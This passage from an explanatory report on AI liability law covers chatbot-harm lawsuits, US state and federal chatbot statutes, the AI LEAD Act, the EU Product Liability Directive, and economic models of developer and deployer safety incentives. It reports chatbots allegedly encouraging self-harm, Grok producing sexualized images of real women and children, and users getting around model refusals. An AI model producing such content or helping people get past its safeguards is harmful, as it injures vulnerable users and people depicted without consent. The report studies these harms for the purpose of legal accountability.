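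NBC Palm Springs' *State of Florida Files Landmark Lawsuit Against OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* calls the attempt to make Altman personally liable highly unusual. That attempt could affect decisions more than the amount of money at stake, because shareholders ultimately pay a company's penalty, while the executive who chose the launch date may lose nothing. But courts seldom make executives pay unless they took part in the wrongdoing, so Florida will need evidence of what Altman personally decided.

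The suit's breadth is a weakness, because its claims against ChatGPT range from addiction and cognitive decline to suicides and violence, and the evidence for these varies widely. The claim about cognitive decline relies partly on an MIT brain-recording study with only 54 participants. The violence claims raise a further problem, since another person chose to commit the crime. In a private suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

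OpenAI responded to Florida by citing its age-prediction system, its tools for parents, and training that helps ChatGPT recognize distress and refer people to support. It introduced several of these only after the Raines sued.

### What the chatbot statutes require

A family suing for negligence has to persuade a jury that a reasonable developer would have had a particular safeguard, though a statute can settle that question in advance. Governor Newsom signed California's SB 243 in October 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It covers companion chatbots, meaning those that can sustain a humanlike social relationship.

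Operators must tell users that they are talking to AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. They must have and publish a procedure for keeping the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and the procedure must include referral to a crisis service. Operators must also give users they know to be minors a reminder every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images for those users. From July 2027, operators must report their crisis referrals to the state every year.

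Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, on the same day. It would have barred companies from offering minors companion chatbots that were "foreseeably capable" of encouraging self-harm, among other dangers. Few developers could rule that out, because they can't fully predict a chatbot's answers, and Newsom wrote that the bill might lead to a total ban for minors.

Later that month, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed the federal GUARD Act, which would explicitly impose such a ban and require age verification for every chatbot user.

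Washington state enacted a companion chatbot law in March 2026 that takes effect in January 2027. It resembles SB 243 but also forbids manipulative techniques that keep minors emotionally engaged. Oregon enacted a similar law that spring.

The last column of the table shows the cost of the example safeguard divided by the price of one violation, assuming the developer is certain to pay.

| Law | Who can sue | Price of a breach | Violations that would cost $100 million |
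|---|---|---|---|
| SB 243 (California) | People injured by the violation | Actual loss or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees | 100,000 at the minimum |
| AB 1064 (vetoed) | Attorney general; harmed children | $25,000 per violation to the state; actual and punitive damages to the child | 4,000 |
| GUARD Act (proposed) | Federal and state attorneys general | Up to $100,000 per violation | 1,000 |
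| Washington's law | Attorney general; injured users | Up to $7,500 per violation to the state; damages to the user | About 13,300 |

SB 243's $1,000 minimum has limited effect, because a teenager who never got a three-hour reminder but suffered no injury can't sue, and in a case like Raine's the actual loss would be thousands of times larger. The law probably helps families more by giving them a specific duty to cite and making the company pay their lawyers if they win. An attorney general might also treat each breach as an unlawful practice under the unfair competition law and seek $2,500 for it.

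The chatbot statutes also leave it unclear how courts will count violations. California legislators avoided this problem in AB 1043, a law on age information in app stores that takes effect in 2027, by setting penalties per affected child of up to $2,500 for negligent violations and $7,500 for intentional ones. A developer whose negligence affects a million children therefore risks up to $2.5 billion in penalties.

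### Did the suits and laws change the products?

Both companies changed their products while suits and bills accumulated.

| Date | Suits, laws and inquiries | Product changes |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | | Character.AI drops its rating of 12 and over |
| October 2024 | Garcia sues | Character.AI announces a crisis-line pop-up and changes for minors |
| December 2024 | Texas families sue Character.AI | Character.AI announces a separate model for teenagers |
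| May 2025 | Conway lets most of Garcia's case proceed | |
| August 2025 | The Raines sue on the 26th | OpenAI releases GPT-5 early in the month; on the 26th it promises better safeguards in long conversations |
| September 2025 | The Federal Trade Commission questions seven chatbot companies | ChatGPT gets parental controls |
| October 2025 | Newsom signs SB 243 and vetoes AB 1064 on the 13th; senators introduce the GUARD Act on the 28th | On the 29th, Character.AI announces an end to open-ended chats for under-18s |
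| January 2026 | SB 243 takes effect; Character.AI and Google settle | ChatGPT starts estimating users' ages |
| March 2026 | Washington enacts its law | |
| June 2026 | Florida sues OpenAI | |

The dates fit the view that lawsuits made the companies act. The companies were not responding to an actual penalty, because no court had ordered either of them to pay anything when it made these changes. SB 243 alone cannot explain Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats, because the law did not require one and had not yet taken effect.

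But the dates don't show whether the threat of damages or other pressures prompted the changes. A new law, a veto and a Senate bill all came in October 2025, when a federal inquiry was already under way and press coverage was constant. Some changes also started before the suits. Fortune (2025) reports OpenAI's statement that GPT-5, released weeks before the Raines sued, was already less sycophantic and less likely to encourage emotional reliance than GPT-4o. Engineers can't build parental controls from nothing in a month, so OpenAI may have brought forward work it had planned.

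A news story was apparently enough to make Meta change its chatbots. In August 2025, after Reuters published internal guidelines that had allowed some romantic talk with children, the company began training the chatbots to avoid romantic conversations and discussions of self-harm with teenagers. Isolating the effect of lawsuits would take stronger evidence, such as internal emails about legal risk or a comparison of how fast sued and unsued companies changed. The timeline also records only announcements, and nobody has published data that would show whether fewer teenagers came to harm.

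### Grok: safeguards that changed within days

In late December 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began posting large numbers of images in which it had undressed real women and, in some cases, children. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026) cites an analysis of 20,000 Grok images from the week after Christmas, more than half of which depicted people in minimal clothing. In a letter dated 16 January, Bonta told xAI to stop creating and distributing such material and to report within five days on the steps it was taking. Because the letter was not a court order, ignoring it carried no automatic penalty.

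By then xAI had acted. Nolan reported on 9 January that Musk had restricted Grok's image tools. By 15 January X, the social network where most of the images appeared, had said Grok would no longer edit photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothes. In the meantime, Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, and Britain's communications regulator had opened an investigation. The images were public, many were plainly illegal, and anyone could check whether Grok still made them. None of this is true of a private conversation between a teenager and a chatbot, and Character.AI took a year after Garcia's suit to end open-ended chats for minors.

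The fix was quick but unreliable. Reuters reporters still got sexualized images from Grok in early February, even after telling it that the people shown had not consented. No regulator appears to have collected a fine over the images by early December 2026. The episode is therefore weak evidence of whether fines work, though it suggests that xAI could have added the restrictions earlier at little cost.

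### Cutting off vulnerable people, and checking everyone's identity

Some people in distress talk to a chatbot because they have nobody else or are ashamed to tell anyone they know. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or more than a million people, have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. A developer afraid of lawsuits may tell its model to end all such conversations. In a 2024 survey led by Bethanie Maples at Stanford, 3 percent of 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika said it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. These were self-reports with no comparison group, but even a small real effect would be worth keeping.

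Some of the families' lawyers share part of this worry. Nolan reports that when Character.AI announced its ban for minors, they told Fortune they were concerned about the psychological effect of suddenly cutting off teenagers who had become dependent. The company phased in the ban, starting with a two-hour daily limit.

The Raines' proposed remedy, as the Los Angeles Times describes it, is also narrower than a ban on the subject. A chatbot could end a discussion of methods and still talk about despair, give a crisis number, or alert a parent. SB 243 allows this because it requires a referral procedure but does not require operators to end the conversation. The risk of companies restricting too much is greater under AB 1064's standard, where a cautious company's only safe course might be to exclude minors altogether.

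Age rules affect adults too, because a company can't identify children without checking everyone's age. Many adults would hesitate to ask a chatbot about their mental health if they had to submit a passport first. In October 2025, the messaging service Discord disclosed that a breach at a contractor had exposed images of about 70,000 users' identity documents, collected largely to check ages.

Goldman argued in 2025 that the First Amendment forbids compulsory age checks online, so an app can't be legally defective for lacking one. A month after Conway's ruling, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornography sites. Goldman's argument is therefore untenable as a categorical rule, though a chatbot that helps with homework and grief is very different from a pornography site.

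Developers can also avoid asking most people for documents to prove their age. OpenAI estimates a user's age from how the person uses ChatGPT, applies teenage settings when unsure, and asks for proof of age only from adults who want those settings removed. This protects privacy better but mistakes some adults for teenagers and some teenagers for adults.

SB 243 avoids identity checks by covering only users the operator knows to be minors, which gives companies a reason not to find out users' ages. AB 1043 should weaken that incentive from 2027. A parent will enter a child's age when setting up a phone or computer, and the device will send an age bracket to apps. A developer that receives it will legally count as knowing the user's age range, without anyone having to upload identity documents.

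## Treating AI systems as products: liability for defective design

Garcia's case against Character.AI settled before a jury could decide whether the app's design was defective, and the Raines' case against OpenAI has not reached trial. American courts still disagree about whether such software is a product, and a plaintiff who can't show that it is can't use product liability law. A European directive that takes effect on 9 December 2026 defines software as a product, and American proposals would do the same for AI.

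### How a court would judge a missing filter

A product can be defective because one copy was made incorrectly, because it lacked a warning, or because the whole design was unsafe. A missing guardrail is usually a design problem, since every user gets the same model. In many American states, a person suing over a design has to identify a safer one that the maker could feasibly have used. The court then weighs the expense and drawbacks of that safer design, including any loss of usefulness, against the harm it would have prevented. California law is more favorable to claimants. Once they show that the design caused the injury, the maker has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

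This comparison resembles Hand's formula for negligence, but the court judges the product, not the engineers' conduct, so a developer that tested diligently can still lose.

Suppose the developer in the running example releases a chatbot without a filter that checks answers about medicines for dangerous doses and combinations. The main rival chatbots all have one. A user asks whether she can take two drugs together, is wrongly told that she can, and suffers kidney damage. Her lawyers cite the rivals' filters as the safer design.

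The filter would cost $30 million a year to run and would block some sound answers, a loss the court values at $20 million. Without the filter, 2,000 users a year suffer injuries averaging $100,000, or $200 million in total. If the filter would prevent 80 percent of that harm, it would save $160 million at a total cost of $50 million, so the design without it is defective. But if the filter blocked enough sound answers to raise that loss to $150 million, the total cost would be $180 million and the developer should win.

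The rivals' filters help the user mainly by showing that such a filter is feasible and affordable. They don't decide the case, because a rival's product for hospitals may need a stricter filter than a general chatbot. The developer could also be liable if no rival had a filter, as Hand's ruling on the tugs without radios shows. The user's case is harder to win when nobody has built a safeguard that works, because a claimant who can't name a better design will usually lose. For example, developers still can't reliably stop people from using prompts to get around a model's refusals.

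The plaintiff also has to show that the filter would have prevented her own injury. A filter that caught only 40 percent of dangerous answers would save $80 million and still be worth its cost, but it would more likely than not have missed the answer that injured her. An expert may be able to settle this by running her saved conversation through a rival's filter many times and counting how often it blocks the answer, which is a more exact repetition than anyone can make of a car crash.

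Whether the developer installs the filter depends on how many injured users would recover damages. If one in ten sued and recovered the full loss, the filter would save the developer $16 million a year in damages, less than its $50 million cost. The filter would save more than it costs only if more than about 31 percent recovered their full losses.

### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the *AI LEAD Act* in the U.S. Senate in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products under federal law. Hawley argues in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies* that parents can already sue the maker of a defective toy car.

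A developer would be liable if any of the following caused the harm:

- it failed to take reasonable care in designing the system;
- it failed to take reasonable care in giving instructions or warnings;
- the system did not live up to an express warranty, meaning a specific promise about it;
- the system was defective and unreasonably dangerous when people used or misused it in a foreseeable way.

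The last ground is strict liability. The definition of design includes the choice of training data, testing, fine-tuning, and "unexpected skills or behaviors" that appear in the system. A developer therefore couldn't defend itself by saying nobody programmed the behavior.

For a defective design, the claimant normally has to prove that a reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk. This proof isn't needed if the design is "manifestly unreasonable." Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* points out that the bill doesn't define this term. The same words appear in the American Law Institute's 1998 summary of product liability law, which gives the example of an exploding cigar. No safer version would preserve the joke, but a court can still find the design defective because the risk of burns outweighs the cigar's value as a joke. An AI equivalent might be an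 app whose only function is to undress people in photographs.

The bill leaves unclear whether every claimant must name a safer design. Its rule about alternative designs refers to claims based on reasonable care but not to those based on strict liability. If judges read the rule literally, a claimant could avoid it by suing in strict liability. The bill would then be much tougher than ordinary design-defect law, especially for failures that nobody knows how to prevent.

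Two other rules would help claimants. A court could infer a defect when an accident is of a kind that defects ordinarily cause. A system that broke an applicable safety statute would automatically count as defective as to the risks the statute addresses. For example, a chatbot operator that ignored California's rules on suicidal users might lose on that point without the court weighing any costs.

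The bill puts most of the liability on developers. A deployer would be liable in the same way only if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. Otherwise the court would have to dismiss the deployer if the developer was part of the case and able to pay. If the developer was insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer would be liable in its place and could try to recover the money later.

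The bill bars developers from using contract terms that waive a user's rights, rule out a forum or procedure, or unreasonably limit liability, and it protects deployers from similar terms. The ban appears to cover clauses that send disputes to private arbitration or forbid class actions. In the medicine example, 10 percent of injured users get paid, and the filter would be worthwhile if 31 percent did. Class actions could do more than larger awards to raise that share.

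The bill would let individuals, groups of individuals, state attorneys general and the US attorney general sue in federal court. The US attorney general could also seek civil penalties, but the bill doesn't set their size. The bill mentions harm to businesses but gives them no right to sue, so a company such as Hugging Face would have to rely on a government to sue or use other law. The bill overrides state law only where the two conflict and lets states add stronger protections.

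Supporters of the AI LEAD Act include the American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers and so has an interest in more lawsuits. Two more senators joined as sponsors in March 2026, according to the legislation tracker PolicyRisk. The bill was still in the Judiciary Committee in June, according to PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act*. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. State legislators have begun to copy the idea. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act* (2026), a February bill, has similar rules for developers and deployers.

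### The European Union's Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, replaces a law from 1985. It makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they were not at fault, and it treats software as a product whether it runs on a phone or in the cloud. Its introductory notes specifically mention AI systems.

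The notes also say that information is not a product. A developer could argue that a chatbot's wrong answer about medicines is only information, like a misprinted dose in an e-book. The injured user would reply that her claim is about the missing filter, much as Conway separated an app's design from the ideas in its conversations. European courts will have to decide whether to treat such claims as being about information or about design.

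A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A user who sues doesn't have to identify a safer design, but doing so would help her case. A better rival product can't prove a defect by itself, so rivals' filters would only be evidence of what people can reasonably expect. A list of warnings can't make an unsafe product acceptable. According to the notes, a manufacturer that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behavior remains liable for the harm that behavior causes.

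The directive's largest change for AI may be in how people prove their claims. In much of Europe, a person suing a company sees far fewer of its internal documents than an American would. Under the directive, a claimant who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can have the court order the company to disclose the evidence it holds. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and judges can keep trade secrets confidential. If the company fails to comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.

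The court also presumes a defect if the product did not comply with a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the harm. Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused any harm typical of such defects. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant has to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. One example in the notes is a claimant who would otherwise have to explain how an AI system works internally. The developer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

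These rules could make breaking the AI Act more expensive. If judges treat the Act's duties as mandatory safety rules, a developer that the Commission has fined may also face damages claims from users who no longer have to prove a defect.

But the directive covers only some kinds of harm, and only to people. Developers can be liable for death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and the loss of personal files. The directive excludes purely financial losses, so someone who lost their savings to a voice-cloning fraud would probably have to rely on another law. For the harms it covers, neither a contract nor a national law can cap what the developer owes.

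A developer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, even with the most advanced knowledge available. This defense would help with a previously unknown kind of failure, but not with a known weakness that nobody has managed to fix. A developer that can update its model also remains responsible for defects that scientific advances make discoverable after launch. Finland's draft law omits the defense, according to *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025).

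The directive applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. Older models stay under the 1985 rules unless their developers substantially modify them. Each of the 27 member states also has to write the directive into its own law, and most were late. In August, the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, while twelve other states had drafts. The German parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reported that, five days before the deadline, Austria's government had not yet sent a bill to parliament.

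Delay matters because people generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company. National judges must interpret existing law to fit the directive as far as they can, but an Austrian injured in January may still have a weaker case than a Hungarian with the same injury.

In 2022, the Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for cases that product liability doesn't cover. It would have made it easier to prove that a careless developer or deployer caused harm, including discrimination. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 to simplify EU law. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that in October 2026 Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new version. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, wants it to cover testing and development. That would fill a gap, because the new product liability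 directive doesn't apply to a model that a company has neither sold nor put into commercial use in Europe.

Arba Kokalari, a center-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full set of rules. Those rules may be complete on prevention, but the Act's fines don't compensate people who were harmed.

### A model bill for the most capable systems

In July 2026, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a bill for state legislators to copy. It covers models that can do at least two broad kinds of mental work and that could kill or seriously injure people, or disrupt critical infrastructure, if they ran without human control. It can apply to a developer that doesn't reach the computing threshold in SB 53.

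The bill leaves each state's test for a defect in place but tells courts what to consider when they apply it to a frontier model:

- whether a person could realistically have understood, directed and stopped the model in time;
- whether its guardrails were reasonably robust against foreseeable attempts to get around them;
- whether the developer protected the model's weights and monitored its behavior after release;
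- whether testing before release was rigorous and independent enough for the model's capabilities.

This makes guardrails central to the case, whereas the Senate bill never mentions them. But the institute doesn't say how to weigh the factors, so a jury could excuse the missing medicine filter because the developer's other testing was excellent, or find the model defective despite that testing. Neither following industry practice nor arguing that the model acted on its own would be a complete defense.

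Developers would also have to keep test results, incident reports and logs of the model's behavior for six years. If the records were missing, the court could assume that they would have hurt the developer's case. This rule would counter the incentive that California's suit against OpenAI gives companies not to count their models' escapes.

The table applies all three texts to the user with kidney damage.

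| Question | AI LEAD Act | EU directive | Institute's model bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must she show about the design? | A reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk, unless the design was manifestly unreasonable | The chatbot lacked the safety the public is entitled to expect | A defect under state law, with guardrails and testing among the factors |
| What if the developer withholds its test results? | Ordinary court rules apply | The court presumes a defect | The court may assume the worst on the points they concern |
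| What if a pharmacy's app supplied the model unchanged? | The court dismisses the pharmacy if the developer is in the case and can pay | The app's maker and the developer can both owe the full amount | The pharmacy can owe the full amount if it helped cause the harm |

The institute's bill would also void contracts that make a deployer cover the developer's liability. The developer could still ask a court to divide the damages according to how much each company contributed to the harm.

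### Does product liability make products safer?

Economists disagree about how much product liability improves safety. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, argue that it adds little safety for many widely sold products, because customers already avoid products with a bad reputation and regulators already set safety standards. Studies of several such products found little sign that liability had made them safer.

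Liability is also expensive to run. According to Polinsky and Shavell, getting one dollar to an injured person through the courts costs more than a dollar in legal expenses on average. Companies pass these costs on to buyers, some of whom then go without a useful product. But Polinsky and Shavell accept that liability may be worthwhile where market pressure and regulation are weak.

The law professors Goldberg and Zipursky (2010) replied in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* that this conclusion was far too broad, because finding little effect for a few products doesn't show that liability fails for the thousands of others. They also objected to judging the law only by accident rates and costs. In their view, the law gives people a right to hold a company answerable for injuring them, which has value even when the company doesn't change its product.

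Lawsuits can also increase the reputational and regulatory pressure on a company. The Raines disclosed in their complaint how many of their son's messages OpenAI's system had flagged, which customers and legislators could not have found out on their own. Analysts who treat reputation and regulation as separate from liability will miss this effect.

How much product liability adds for AI depends on the harm. It may add mostly legal fees where business customers can test a model before they buy it. It can do more for chatbot users and for people who have no dealings with the developer, because they exert little or no market pressure. Regulation of many of these harms is weak in the United States, where no agency has to approve a chatbot before release and California's SB 53 covers only catastrophic risks. It is stronger in the EU.

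Publicity worked quickly with Grok's image tools, but it does much less about scattered wrong answers in private conversations, so liability is more useful for those.

In the medicine filter example, society gains $110 million a year if the fear of lawsuits makes the developer install a filter that it would otherwise have left out. That gain would cover substantial legal costs. If the developer would have installed the filter anyway to keep up with its rivals, lawsuits over the remaining injuries add legal costs without improving safety. Design-defect claims are easiest to make when other companies already use the safeguard, which is also when the market is most likely to demand it. Legal and market pressure are both weak for safeguards that nobody has built yet.

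### Open models, criminals and juries

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't monitor what people do with it, update every copy or take it back. Anyone with modest skills can retrain the model to remove its refusals. Developers of such open-weight models object that liability for what strangers do with them would end the open release of models, which helps researchers, small companies and people who want to keep their data on their own machines.

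The EU exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds it into a product is liable for the result. Under the AI LEAD Act, a developer would not be strictly liable for harm caused solely by a substantial modification that it neither authorized nor could reasonably have anticipated. This exception may protect developers less than it seems to, because people in the field expect users to remove a model's refusals. The institute's bill explicitly keeps a developer liable for changes that it knew or should have known the release would enable.

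The requirement to name a safer design would still protect many open releases. A claimant could propose removing detailed material on weapons from the training data, so that bypassing the model's safeguards would expose less dangerous information. But if the claimant argues only that the developer should never have published the weights, a court may decide that an unpublished model is a different product, not a safer design.

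Companies also object to paying for other people's crimes, since carmakers aren't usually sued when bank robbers escape in their cars. However, manufacturers have long had to plan for foreseeable misuse, and a design claim succeeds only if a reasonable safeguard would have reduced the danger. A developer therefore pays for leaving out that safeguard, without having to guarantee that it would stop every crime.

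Under European law, if a hacker exploits a weakness in an AI agent and wipes a user's family photographs, the developer owes just as much as if no hacker had been involved. It is harder to hold the developer liable when a criminal asks a model for help, because the model worked as its user wanted and the directive's notes describe foreseeable use in terms of lawful behavior. The criminal's victims would have a better chance of compensation under either American text.

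Juries are mainly a concern in the United States. Jurors see one badly injured person and never meet the many users who benefited from the same design. They also know that the harm occurred, so a risk that looked remote to engineers can seem obvious in court. Damages can change so much within one case that a developer can't budget for them. In 1978, a California jury ordered Ford to pay $125 million in punitive damages over the Pinto's fuel tank, and the judge cut the amount to $3.5 million.

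Judges can exclude unreliable experts and lower excessive awards, and appeals courts can correct both. Requiring the claimant to name a specific alternative design further limits how far a jury can speculate. These controls work less well if the rules change after the fact. The AI LEAD Act would apply to new lawsuits over past harm. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* says this raises concerns about due process and fairness. Retroactive liability could compensate families for past losses, but it can't improve a model released years ago.

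## Penalizing the model maker or the business that uses the model: two economic models

When a hospital's chatbot gives dangerous advice, the model's developer and the deployer that built the chatbot may both have contributed. A law can penalize either or both. The AI LEAD Act would put most of the liability on developers, while California's SB 243 binds whoever operates a companion chatbot, even if another company made the model.

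A model's developer and the business that deploys it each know something the other doesn't. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) explains that developers know where their models tend to fail but not how customers will use them. Deployers adapt the model to the setting where harm occurs, but they are often smaller and less technically capable. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) draws on Shavell's work for the standard economic advice to put liability on whoever can reduce the harm most cheaply. If several companies can each reduce it, the law should exempt none of them, because an exempt company will do too little to prevent harm.

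Two papers model how an AI developer and a deployer each respond when the law constrains the other. Their conclusions differ on whether a low safety standard for deployers can make the final product more dangerous.

### How a low standard for deployers can backfire

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a regulator, a developer, and a deployer that adapts the developer's model for one field, such as medicine. They act in this order:

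1. The regulator announces a minimum safety level, or floor, for the developer's model, for the finished product, or for both.
2. The two companies agree on how to split the revenue.
3. The developer decides how safe to make its model.
4. The deployer decides how much safety to add, or drops the product, in which case neither company earns anything.

Suppose each point of safety in the finished product brings in $1 million, which the companies split equally. Adding x points costs a company x²/100 million dollars, so 10 points cost $1 million and 20 points cost $4 million. These are the paper's own cost and revenue settings, converted into points and dollars. If the developer supplies D points and the finished product has S points, their profits in millions of dollars are:

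developer: S/2 − D²/100

deployer: S/2 − (S − D)²/100

Without any rule, the deployer adds safety until another point would cost more than the $500,000 it would bring in. The deployer therefore adds 25 points, however many the developer added. The developer faces the same costs and also adds 25. The product has 50 points in total, and each company earns $25 million, spends $6.25 million and keeps $18.75 million.

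Now the regulator requires 40 points in the finished product and nothing of the developer. The product already meets this standard, but the rule makes it profitable for the developer to stop its safety work, which saves $6.25 million. Before the rule, stopping would have cut the product's safety by 25 points and cost the developer $12.5 million in revenue. Under the rule, the deployer has to reach 40 points to sell anything, so safety falls by only 10 points and the developer loses only $5 million. The developer therefore stops its safety work and ends up $1.25 million ahead. The deployer spends $16 million and keeps $4 million, which is still better than dropping the product.

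Any floor between 37.5 and 50 points has this effect. Below 37.5, the developer would lose too much revenue by stopping. Above 50, the rule raises safety.

| Rule | Developer adds | Deployer adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Deployer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 25 | 50 | $18.75 million | $18.75 million |
| 40 for the product | 0 | 40 | 40 | $20 million | $4 million |
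| 100 for the product | 29 | 71 | 100 | $41.4 million | $0 |
| 50 for the developer | 50 | 25 | 75 | $12.5 million | $31.25 million |
| 50 for the developer, 100 for the product | 50 | 50 | 100 | $25 million | $25 million |

A strict standard for the product alone also brings safety to 100, but the developer does just enough to keep the deployer in business and takes all the profit. When each company has its own minimum standard, both earn more than without regulation.

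The developer and the deployer could have agreed to supply 50 points each without a law, but the deployer moves last. Once the developer had supplied its 50, the deployer could add 25 instead of 50 and make $31.25 million instead of $25 million. That would leave the developer with $12.5 million, so it wouldn't supply 50 points in the first place. A law that binds both companies makes the agreement enforceable. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may be why some companies ask for regulation.

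### How general the result is

In the safety-only version, a floor can backfire whenever both companies get some of the revenue, though this is less likely when the developer's share is small. If the developer gets 20 percent, only floors between 45 and 50 points backfire, because the developer was doing little safety work to begin with.

The rule can still backfire if the companies renegotiate the revenue split after learning of it. In the paper's worked example, the floor is equivalent to 49 points. The split that maximizes the companies' joint profit gives the developer about 88 percent of the revenue, and final safety falls from 50 points to 49, a loss of only 2 percent. With the equal split, the largest possible loss is about a quarter.

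In a revised version from June 2025, Laufer and colleagues let both companies invest in performance as well as safety. They prove that if costs rise with the square of the investment and the companies would have invested in both without regulation, some low floor for the deployer backfires. A floor for the developer alone never backfires.

Yildirim (2026), in *Weak AI Regulation Is Worse Than No Regulation, Researchers Claim*, reported that the paper was published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in July. The headline is too broad, because the danger comes from weak rules aimed mainly at deployers. Laufer explains in Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* that a weak rule is one that sets a minimum safety standard no higher than the level companies would have reached anyway. "Weak" doesn't refer to the size of the fine, since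 the paper's economic model assumes that companies always comply.

The rule doesn't backfire if the fine is small enough. In the example, a deployer that receives a model with no safety work can spend $16 million to reach 40 points and keep $4 million. If it ignores the rule, it adds its usual 25 points and keeps $6.25 million before any penalty. The developer can therefore do no safety work and count on the deployer to comply only if the expected penalty exceeds $2.25 million. If the deployer has a 10 percent chance of paying, the fine must be above $22.5 million. A smaller fine may still let the developer cut back partway. But with a $1 million fine and the same 10 percent chance, the developer can't rely on the deployer to comply, and neither company changes its behavior.

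### Tsoy's model: deployers that make up the difference

Tsoy reaches a more reassuring conclusion about low standards. The competing deployers in this model could be travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers unqualified legal advice about cancellations. The model has four stages:

1. The developer enters the market and chooses how much safety training to do.
2. Each deployer bargains with the developer over the fee for using the model.
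3. Each deployer chooses how much safety training to add.
4. The deployers compete for customers by choosing how much to sell.

A deployer's cost for each unit it sells, such as a booking, is

c = a + b / N^β, where N = k + n^ρ.

- a is the cost that would remain even with a perfectly trained model.
- b sets the cost of accidents that more training could prevent, including fines and lost reputation.
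- n is the number of examples in the developer's safety training, and k is the number the deployer adds.
- ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how well the developer's general training carries over to the deployer's task.
- N is the resulting amount of useful training.
- β measures how quickly accidents become rarer as N grows.

Suppose a is $2, b is $1, and β and ρ are both 0.5. The developer trains the model on 10,000 examples, which are worth as much as 100 of a travel agency's own examples. If the agency adds 300 of its own, N is 400 and each booking costs $2.05, including 5 cents for preventable accidents. If the agency adds none, N is 100 and preventable accidents cost 10 cents per booking.

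Each deployer keeps adding examples until the next one would cost more than it saves. Since every example costs the same, it stops at a fixed total, assumed here to be 400. If the developer had done almost nothing, the agency would have added about 400 examples itself.

### Too much training by deployers, too little by the developer

Competition gives deployers another reason to invest in safety. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals. Part of its gain is therefore its rivals' loss, so the industry as a whole gains less than the agency does. With five deployers and moderately similar products (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), each aims for about 76 percent more useful training than would maximize the industry's profits. That isn't necessarily too much for customers, because the industry's profits don't include their benefits. But adding more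 competitors can reduce each deployer's training, because each has fewer sales over which to spread the cost.

The developer has the opposite problem because it pays for training before it negotiates any fees, so the money is already spent whatever the deployers offer. If it gets half of the gain and charges a flat subscription, it uses 10,000 examples in this case, a quarter of the 40,000 that would be best for the industry. With 40,000 examples from the developer, each deployer could add 200 instead of 300. Everyone would gain if the deployers together paid the developer for the extra work, but each negotiates separately.

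As long as deployers still add their own training, this underinvestment wastes money but doesn't make the product less safe. It affects safety only when the developer does so much training that deployers add none.

### What standards and fines do in Tsoy's model

In Proposition 6.1, Tsoy considers a minimum safety level for the deployers' finished products. A minimum no higher than the level they already aim for has no effect. If the minimum is higher, the deployers meet it, and the developer does at least as much training as before.

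According to Proposition 6.2, setting a minimum safety level for the developer never lowers final safety, but it may not raise it, because deployers cut back on safety as the developer does more.

| Rule | Developer's examples | Worth to each deployer | Each deployer adds | Useful total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 100 | 300 | 400 |
| Deployers must reach 300 | 10,000 | 100 | 300 | 400 |
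| Deployers must reach 500 | 10,000 | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Developer must use 40,000 | 40,000 | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| Developer must use 250,000 | 250,000 | 500 | 0 | 500 |

Requiring 40,000 examples from the developer fixes its underinvestment and saves the deployers money, but doesn't make customers safer. A regulator would have to require more than 160,000 examples to improve safety.

Fines for accidents raise b. If higher fines doubled b to $2, each deployer would raise its target from 400 to about 635, and preventable accidents would become about 21 percent rarer. Halving preventable accidents would take an eightfold increase in b, because each additional example prevents fewer accidents than the last. The model isn't reliable for an increase that large, since its formulas are approximations for small accident costs. The developer would still use 10,000 examples, because deployers value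 its training only for the examples it saves them, and a fine doesn't change the price of an example.

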